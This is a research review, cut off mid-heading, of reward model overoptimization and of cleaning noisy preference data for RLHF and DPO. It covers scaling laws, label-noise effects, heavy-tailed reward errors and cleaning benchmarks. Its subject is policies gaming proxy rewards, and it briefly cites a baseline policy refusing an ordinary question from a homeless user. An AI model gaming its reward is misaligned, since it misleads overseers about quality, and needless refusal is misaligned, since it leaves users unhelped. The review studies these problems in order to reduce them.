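Measuring overoptimization takes far more human judgements of quality than most researchers could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

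Overoptimization occurred even though these labels contained no errors relative to the gold reward, so cleaning can at most delay or reduce it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the gold reward as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. They fitted these curves, where $a$ and $b$ replace their $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to avoid confusion with the KL coefficient:

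$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

The two coefficients roughly correspond to two kinds of error. If the proxy's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise, as in the earlier best-of-n formula, optimization partly selects for responses whose noise happens to be high, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton link this loss to $a$. They attribute the eventual decline, and most of $b$, to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers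 were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

More training data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to it. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

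### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, $a - 2bd$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

At twice this distance the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning the derivative is $a - b\log d - b$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

A higher $a$ or a lower $b$ moves both peaks outward, but the peak for reinforcement learning is much more sensitive. Raising $a/b$ from 4 to 5 moves the best-of-n peak from a distance of 2 to 2.5. The same change multiplies the peak distance for reinforcement learning by 2.7 and the KL divergence there by 7.4.

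Cleaning might improve one coefficient and worsen the other. The following table compares an original reward model with two possible cleaned versions under best-of-n sampling, using invented coefficients.

| Distance $d$ | Approximate $n$ | Original ($a=1$, $b=0.25$) | Lower $b$ ($a=1$, $b=0.2$) | Higher $a$ and $b$ ($a=1.2$, $b=0.35$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
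| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Highest gold reward at any $n$ | | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.03 |

The reward model in the last column does best with six draws, matches the original at 147 and does much worse at 22,000. Cleaning could produce this result if it corrected mistakes about ordinary responses but taught the reward model to give very high scores to curt ones. The reward model with the lower $b$ looks only slightly better than the original with six draws, but it is the only one that does much better at the best setting. A developer who tested at a single small $n$ would therefore choose the wrong cleaning method.

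### Random errors

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment with open models and added label noise. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter policy had written to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset they reversed 25% of the labels, which is about how often human annotators disagree.

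The clearest evidence that label noise makes overoptimization start earlier comes from their replication of the original best-of-n curves. They used noisy labels because overoptimization was hard to observe with clean ones, even with up to 12,500 sampled responses per prompt. In this setup, removing all the random errors pushed most of the decline beyond the range they could practically test. With PPO and noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

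The main experiment used ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. A conservative ensemble uses the lowest of the five scores, or subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. For best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The difference between these percentages is not a reliable measure of the damage done by noise, because the same improvement is a larger percentage when the single reward model does worse to begin with. Win rates were nearly the same, with the ensemble that penalizes disagreement beating single reward models on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy labels.

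Ensembles work here because random label errors lead each reward model to make somewhat different mistakes. With noisy labels, the five models disagreed much more from the start, and their disagreement grew about 2.5 times as PPO optimized their average score. If the labels consistently favoured long answers, all five would probably learn that preference, leaving little disagreement to penalize.

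Validation loss did not reliably predict which reward models would resist overoptimization. Among the five that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, however, had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss resist overoptimization about equally well. Influence scores predict validation loss, so they may not capture why only some of those five models overoptimized.

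A short calculation gives a sense of how much random errors cost. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, the recorded probability that one response wins is

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

The errors multiply the sensitivity of this probability to the reward gap $\Delta$ by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. For a close pair, they multiply the statistical information in a label by about $(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2$. At 25% noise, a label carries about a quarter as much information on a close pair as a clean one, so 46,000 noisy labels are equivalent to about 11,500 clean labels for such pairs. The loss is larger for clear-cut pairs.

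The value of four times as much information depends on how much data there already is. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The highest gold reward each model reached as $n$ varied up to 8,192 grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 75,000 to 300,000 comparisons provides about a fifth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000.

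Their theory also suggests how far to optimize. For an idealized problem with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\varsigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\varsigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger $K$ stops helping once it exceeds the logarithmic term, so the KL budget should grow with $\log M$. If cleaning were worth four times as much data, it would justify a budget larger by $\log 4$, or about 1.4. That is a real delay, but a modest one.

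Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The peak still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though the fit was slightly looser. These reversals fall mostly on close pairs, where mistakes matter least. The team also did not train any policies; it used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimal policy.

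### Errors that share a direction

More data averages out random label errors, but it makes a reward model more confident in a consistent mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real label errors aren't evenly spread, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that a rater's condition can also shift labels in a consistent direction on certain prompts. A reward model would then learn that shift as though it were a real preference.

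*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of error. It trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's data after flipping some of the labels, then measured how often the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly.

| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Flips that depend on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
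| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels according to length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. These figures measure accuracy rather than the quality of the policy's responses, and the uneven pattern suggests that individual runs vary a good deal. Still, a detector that finds errors that skew the labels in the same direction could be much more useful than its hit rate suggests.

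Random errors can also make a reward model rely more on length, so the distinction isn't absolute. In Wu's label-swapping experiment, the correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. Labels with half of them swapped contain no information about quality, so the reward model relies on a simple feature instead. This may be one reason why random noise makes overoptimization start earlier, since a policy can keep raising its reward by making its answers longer.

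### Rare responses with high scores

Suppose one response in a thousand is bad, but the reward model scores it above all the others. It appears in about 0.2% of random pairs, so correcting the mistake would raise the reward model's accuracy on those pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The error matters much more under stronger optimization. Best-of-n returns the bad response 0.4% of the time with four draws, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000.

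PPO has the same problem, since the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that errors among the highest-reward responses have by far the largest effect on the trade-off between quality and KL divergence. In its simulations, a reward model with such errors gives acceptable win rates at small KL divergence, but they collapse as the divergence grows. Cleaning is unlikely to fix these errors if neither the training pairs nor the validation set contains such high-reward responses.

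A formula from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how weakly this danger depends on accuracy. It covers tasks where answers are either correct or wrong. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves and later gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

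$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The next table applies the formula to three invented reward models, each with $\sigma_c = 1$. Accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Reward model | $\mu_c - \mu_w$ | $\sigma_w$ | Accuracy | $n^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.3 | 73% | 260 |
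| Cleaned, with less variation among wrong answers | 1.0 | 1.2 | 74% | 270,000 |
| Cleaned, with a larger average gap but more variation | 1.2 | 1.5 | 75% | 18 |

A one-point gain in accuracy delays the crossover about a thousandfold in one case, while a two-point gain in the other makes it come earlier, at 18 draws. The formula is a rough approximation, but no reasonable correction would reverse that contrast.

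The danger is greatest when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no improvement in true quality. For example, a policy might give a response with an error above 1,000 points once in every 1,000 attempts, which adds at least one point to its average proxy reward. If errors above $t$ have a probability of $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, this requires a KL divergence of only 0.013. Using errors above a million points once in a million attempts also adds at least one point, and requires only 0.00003. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which isn't heavy-tailed, either version would require about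 1.

A KL penalty therefore offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that would receive extreme scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the score by only around 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests light-tailed errors, although Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of quality. The experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton support that suspicion, because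 light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't have made the gold reward fall. The three reward models in the table above also have light-tailed scores, but their scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, which is enough to cause a decline.

Best-of-$n$ is less exposed to extreme errors because it can only choose among the responses it draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-$n$ avoids the severe failure that KL-penalized training allows. Best-of-$n$ can still get worse as $n$ grows. In simulations with up to 512 draws, *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports a decline for every distribution with clearly heavy-tailed errors and none for normally distributed errors. If the tails were only slightly heavy, the decline would come after 512 draws, and a test that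 stopped there would miss it.

### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policies it trains deteriorate in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

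For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a small $\beta$, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly did. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate among policies of the same size.

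Overoptimization in DPO has a partly different cause from PPO's. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes DPO's problem as overfitting to the dataset, and PPO's as exploiting a reward model's mistakes on newly explored responses. Rafailov and colleagues add that the preference data leaves the DPO policy underdetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The trained policy could do this by giving each 50%, or by giving both zero and always writing C, which nobody has judged.

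A cleaning method would look for contradictory labels, but deleting one of them doesn't solve the problem. The remaining label only requires A to become much more likely than B, and C can still take nearly all the probability. In a toy experiment with a single, uncontradicted preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data. Other remedies change the training method. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reweights the loss to account for the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a conservative ensemble and reports improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

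The most direct evidence on noisy labels in DPO comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, with 5% to 50% of the labels wrong. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to compare each policy's responses with the starting model's, and repeated each experiment five to ten times.

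Each additional ten points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. A policy trained with 45% wrong labels still beat the starting model more than half the time. By these figures, a cleaning method that cut the error rate from 20% to 10% would raise the win rate by less than ten points, and it would have to find half the errors without damaging good labels.

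Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference between completely random flips and two kinds of error that mostly affect close pairs. They conclude that the rate of noise matters rather than its type. But none of their errors favoured a particular feature such as length, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that length-dependent flips do damage.

They also tried filtering out pairs with similar gold rewards. At a suitable threshold, this removed more than half the data and still improved the policy, except when the flips were completely random. The filter evidently ignored the recorded label, since it left the share of random flips unchanged. Influence scores do use the label, so they might help with random flips. But the filter used the gold reward, which no developer has.

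A larger $\beta$ generally didn't help, and with some kinds of noise it made the summaries worse. It should have helped if noise harmed these policies mainly by making overoptimization start earlier. Wrong labels seem to have lowered quality in this experiment even under restrained optimization, whereas in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiment their main effect was an earlier decline.

Overoptimization is another reason to compare cleaning with random removal in DPO. If a policy performs best after a quarter of a pass through the data, a developer who deletes half the pairs and trains for one pass on the remainder will stop closer to that point, even if the deleted pairs were no worse than the ones kept.

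## Cleaning without influence scores, followed by policy training

Several groups have cleaned preference data without influence scores and then trained policies on it. They usually found the bad pairs by looking for labels that conflicted with reward models' scores. Cleaning often improved the policy. The most dependable method removed pairs whose labels conflicted with the scores of a majority of six independent reward models. Flipping the conflicting labels usually made the policy worse, except where researchers had deliberately introduced the errors. Some of the gains may come from training on less data or from wider gaps between reward scores, since few of these experiments control for either.

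### Reward gaps followed by PPO

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data, each with the data in a different random order. For each pair, they averaged the ten values of $\Delta$, the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even after training on those pairs.

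Unlike an influence score, the average gap needs no validation set. It flags any pair that goes against the general pattern of the data, whether the label is a mistake or reflects an unusual preference.

To check the method, the team sorted held-out pairs by average gap and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels on the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, but with only 16.4% on the 500 with the lowest. For pairs with gaps near zero, it agreed with 54.4%, little better than chance. In one training pair with a gap near zero, the two replies to a request for a running routine were almost interchangeable, as both asked what kind the user wanted.

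Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models from Llama 2 7B in four ways. They flipped the suspect labels, added a margin to the loss, did both, or combined the margin with softened labels for pairs whose average gap was negative. A softened label is treated as, say, 90% likely to be right, which stops training from pushing the two scores ever further apart.

The loss normally subtracts a margin from $\Delta$ so that clear-cut pairs need a wider gap, but this also reduces the weight of suspect labels. If the average gap and the new reward model's gap are both −2, their difference is zero, and the pair's weight in training drops from 0.88 to 0.5. The margin-only reward model is therefore a partly cleaned comparison, although the team doesn't count it among its denoising methods.

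The two reward models trained on uncorrected labels, one with the margin and one without, were more accurate on the original validation labels than the three denoised models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since those labels contain the same kinds of error as the training data. The two models' accuracy fluctuated during training on both GPT-4's labels and the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, while the denoised models' accuracy stayed stable.

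The team trained a policy with PPO on each reward model, deliberately omitting the KL penalty. Late in training, the KL divergence rose sharply and erratically with the two uncorrected reward models, but steadily with the three denoised ones. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers to 100 hostile prompts and 100 ordinary requests for help. All four modified reward models produced clearly better policies than the baseline on the hostile prompts, with smaller improvements on the ordinary requests.

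In one example, a homeless user wanted to live in a Walmart. The baseline policy replied that it was an AI and could not answer. The policy trained with softened labels and a margin advised against living there and suggested local organisations that help homeless people.

This is close to a direct test of cleaning, and it didn't use GPT-4 to choose which labels to change. But the margin-only reward model also improved answers to hostile prompts, even though its PPO run was unstable, so corrected labels can't explain all of the improvement. With 100 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about ten points either way. Leaving out the KL penalty also favours any method that delays overoptimization. A baseline with a well-chosen penalty, or one stopped earlier, might have done nearly as well. Wang and colleagues call their own evaluation incomplete and less than rigorous.

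### Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, ranked pairs by the absolute gap between the two responses' reward scores and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. Their filter does not take into account which response the label prefers, so if the reward model scored the roadside answer two points above the Car2Go answer, the mislabelled pair would probably stay in the dataset.

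Their theoretical argument is that an ordinary dataset records one vote per pair, while an ideal one would record the probability $p$ that the preferred response wins. They calculate the squared error that this causes in the loss, and conclude that it is smallest when the gaps are large and consistent. However, the calculation treats $p$ and the score gap as independent, although in the Bradley–Terry model each determines the other. Without that assumption, the error on a single pair is

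$$\Big[\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\Delta\Big]^2.$$

This is zero for an exact tie, peaks at 0.078 at a gap of about 1.3, and falls to 0.020 at a gap of 3. It is a reason to prefer very clear pairs to moderately clear ones, but not to discard ties.

The practical case for discarding pairs with small gaps is stronger. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each. Its judgments matched fewer than half of the labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps and 83% in the fifth with the largest. The labels on small-gap pairs therefore provide little reliable information. The 17% disagreement in the fifth with the largest gaps suggests that the filter also keeps many wrong labels.

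Unlike Wang and colleagues, they included randomly chosen subsets of the same size. They trained reward models on 40% to 100% of their Anthropic training pairs, then used PPO to tune three policies. They also filtered data for DPO, using the implicit reward margin as the gap. The table gives the policies' win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4.

| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
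|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The filtered subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 11 points. Both columns show the best result from several subset sizes, so chance inflates both somewhat relative to the full dataset, which was tested only once. The filtered PPO policies generally did best with 50% to 60% of the data. Lin and colleagues think that stricter filtering makes the reward model learn an oversimplified version of human preferences.

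This improvement barely showed up in ordinary accuracy, which was about the same on held-out pairs for the Llama-2 reward models trained on filtered data as for the others. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over the test pairs, did rise. This measure goes up when a reward model that is right more often than wrong becomes more confident, even if its rankings don't change. For example, if a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and every gap is one point, its calibrated accuracy is 59%. Doubling every score raises it to 65%.

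Here are the two sets of results side by side.

| Experiment | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, flipped or softened labels | Less accurate on the original labels, more stable on GPT-4's | Clearly better on hostile prompts, slightly better on ordinary ones |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B with PPO | About equally accurate, but more confident | Win rate 9.4 points above the best random subset |

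A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have rejected the first kind of cleaning and seen no reason to do the second. Both results fit the earlier argument that policy training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. But if Lin and colleagues used the same KL penalty $\beta$ for every dataset, training on the full data with a smaller $\beta$ might have matched their gain.

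### Thirteen methods compared

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open DPO datasets, found that most task categories contain a noticeable share of pairs in which an independent reward model favours the rejected response. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested ways to handle such pairs. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 cleaning methods, none of which uses influence scores. Its four datasets range from 8,677 training pairs in HelpSteer2 to 160,800 in Anthropic's data.

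The main experiments trained Llama3-8B with DPO, so they test cleaning on a policy with no separate reward model in between. One method had GPT-4o score both responses. The "reward gap" method followed Wang and colleagues, but averaged eight models trained on the target dataset. The voting methods used six public reward models that score above 90 on RewardBench, and flagged a pair if either a majority or all of them preferred the rejected response. Each of these methods has a version that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. Other methods ignored the labels and selected data by features such as prompt complexity.

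The next table gives the average gold reward of the resulting policies, scored by a reward model that had no vote in the cleaning.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
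| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Keep 6,000 complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removing pairs by majority vote raised the gold reward on all four datasets and gave the highest score on each. Yeh and Li repeated the comparison with seven alternatives to DPO, and removal by majority vote raised the gold reward in 26 of 28 cases. With four other base models, the gold reward rose in all eight cases on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

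Two further gold reward models also showed gains in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, on UltraFeedback, one of them scored the uncleaned policy above the policies from all 13 methods. That reward model belongs to the same family as one of the six used for voting, so it wasn't fully independent, though here the relationship didn't help the voting method.

Majority voting has an advantage over influence scores because its six reward models, some with 27 or 70 billion parameters, add knowledge from outside the dataset. A developer who has such models could also use them to train the policy directly. Influence-based cleaning relies on a validation set, which may contain only a few dozen trusted pairs. The reward-gap method is a closer comparison to influence-based cleaning because it uses no outside judges, and its gains from removal were much smaller.

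The results for unanimous voting are hard to explain. It removes only the pairs that all six reward models dispute, which are a subset of the pairs that majority voting removes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gold reward was 6.318 without cleaning, 3.273 with unanimous voting, and 8.478 with majority voting. If the extra pairs that majority voting removes were extremely harmful, they should have hurt the uncleaned policy too.

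Both additional gold reward models rank the three policies in the same order, so the difference isn't specific to one judge. It may reflect variation between training runs, or a setting that happened to work badly with that subset. The benchmark reports one value per combination, with no spread across repeated runs, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

On HelpSteer2, the gold rewards of the DPO-trained Llama3-8B policies form two clusters, one from about 5.2 to 5.8 and the other from 6.4 to 6.8. A gradual improvement in data quality would be unlikely to produce such a gap, so some methods may have landed in the lower cluster because of how training went rather than because they chose the wrong pairs.

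### Removing pairs or flipping labels

Five of the methods have both a removal and a flipping version, which gives 20 direct comparisons across the four datasets. Removal led to a higher gold reward in 16 of them. Compared with no cleaning, removal improved the policy in 13 of the 20 cases and flipping improved it in three.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear questions or instructions. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Models usually answer these prompts with generic or invented text, so neither response should be preferred. Flipping the label keeps the bad pair in the data and trains the policy to prefer the other bad response. Some flagged pairs had correct labels,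 and flipping made them wrong.

The benefit of flipping flagged labels depends on how accurate the flags are. If a share $q$ of the flagged labels is wrong, a share $1-q$ is wrong after flipping. By the earlier formula for random errors, each flipped label then carries $(2q-1)^2$ times as much information about a close pair as a clean label.

| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Value of each flipped label, relative to a clean one |
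|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 55% | 1% |
| 60% | 4% |
| 84% | 46% |

If fewer than 50% of the flipped labels were wrong, flipping creates more errors than it fixes. The last row corresponds to the 500 lowest-gap pairs that Wang and colleagues checked with GPT-4, and flipping makes sense there. The second row corresponds to the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues flagged for length bias with influence scores. Human annotators disagreed with 55% of those labels, excluding ties, so flipping them would add almost no information.

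This also helps to explain why flipping by reward gap worked for Wang and colleagues but mostly failed in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the fifth of pairs with the lowest average gap did worse than guessing, and that flipping those labels made the pairs useful. The next fifth was almost uninformative, whether flipped or not. In the benchmark, Yeh and Li flipped between 10% and 40% of each dataset and reported the best-performing rate. At the higher rates, many of the flipped pairs would have been nearly tied or correctly labeled.

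The benchmark also puts flipping at a disadvantage. Before DPO, Yeh and Li fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred responses in its dataset. Flipping a label therefore changes which response the model imitates as well as which one it later learns to prefer, so a wrong flip trains the policy toward the worse response in both stages.

Some methods don't require a choice between removing a pair and flipping its label. *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects labels during DPO training and can also treat a pair as a tie. A tie suits the two near-identical replies about running better than a preference for either one.

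### How much data to remove

Yeh and Li tested removal rates from 10% to 40% for two methods. The table shows the gold reward after removing the pairs with the smallest average reward gaps.

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
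| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

They conclude that the best removal rate is between 20% and 30%, close to the estimated share of wrong labels in Anthropic's data. The gold rewards don't show such a clear pattern. On UltraFeedback, each additional 10% removed made the policy worse. On Anthropic-HH, removing 10% or 30% helped, while removing 20% hurt slightly. Only six of the 16 cleaned policies beat their uncleaned counterparts.

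The other method compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response, and removes the pairs with the smallest difference. It improved the gold reward in nine of 16 cases. On HelpSteer2, the reward again dipped at 10%, to 5.814, and recovered at 20%. Two quite different filters are unlikely to have removed the same harmful selection of pairs, so the dip probably has more to do with training than with the data.

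The main comparison of all 13 methods uses the best-performing rate for each of these methods, which favours them over methods with no rate to choose. The criterion for "best" also varies. For the reward-gap method on PKU-SafeRLHF, Yeh and Li report the rate with the highest gold reward. On UltraFeedback they report 20%, which had the most wins and ties, although removing 10% gave a higher gold reward. A fair test would choose the rate using separate prompts.

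A more serious gap is the lack of a random-removal control. One method keeps 6,000 complex prompts without checking their labels, which discards about 96% of Anthropic-HH. It still raised the gold reward there from 6.001 to 6.720, more than most of the methods designed to detect wrong labels. With one pass through the data in batches of 64, the policy trained for roughly 94 steps instead of about 2,500. In the earlier experiments on overoptimization, DPO policies could peak after a quarter of a pass, so shorter training alone might explain part of this gain. It could also explain part of the gain from majority voting, which removes data too. On UltraFeedback, however, keeping only 6,000 prompts lowered the gold reward, so less training doesn't always help.

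### Ties, wins and gold rewards

The benchmark's other measure is the win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rates the cleaned policy's response at least as highly as the uncleaned policy's. Counting ties as wins makes cleaning look better than it is. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties and two policies are equally good, the expected rate is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

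If 30% of comparisons were ties, two equally good policies would each score 65%. The tables give only the combined rate of wins and ties, so readers can't tell how many of the reported scores between 60% and 70% represent real improvements.

Judging by the gold reward, cleaning often does not improve the policy. Across 13 methods and four datasets, 45 of the 52 win-tie rates were above 50%, but the gold reward rose in only 22 cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal by unanimous vote had a win-tie rate of 52.5% even though the gold reward nearly halved.

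Among the majority-voting results, win-tie rate and gold reward conflicted most for CPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy. On HelpSteer2, the policy trained on cleaned data had a win-tie rate of 70.5%, but its gold reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305. If 45% of the comparisons were ties, the cleaned policy won 25.5% and lost 29.5%, so both measures would show that it was worse. Even then, a 2.6-point fall in gold reward should have led to more losses. Either GPT-4o missed something that the gold reward model penalised heavily, or the gold reward model was wrong.

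Yeh and Li calculated each win-tie rate from 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgements on 50 pairs of responses and report high agreement. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge but doesn't solve the problem with ties. One of the methods also uses GPT-4o to clean the data, so the judge helped choose that method's training data, although the method didn't do especially well.

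Both measures compare complete training pipelines. The initial fine-tuning also used the cleaned data, so each policy started DPO from a different reference policy. A better result could come from imitating better responses, learning better preferences, or both. ORPO, one of the alternative algorithms, skips the separate fine-tuning stage, and majority voting with removal still raised its gold reward on all four datasets. But ORPO's loss includes a term for imitating the preferred response, so this result doesn't separate the two effects. Starting every DPO run from the same fine-tuned model would have separated them.

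### Correction with a small clean dataset

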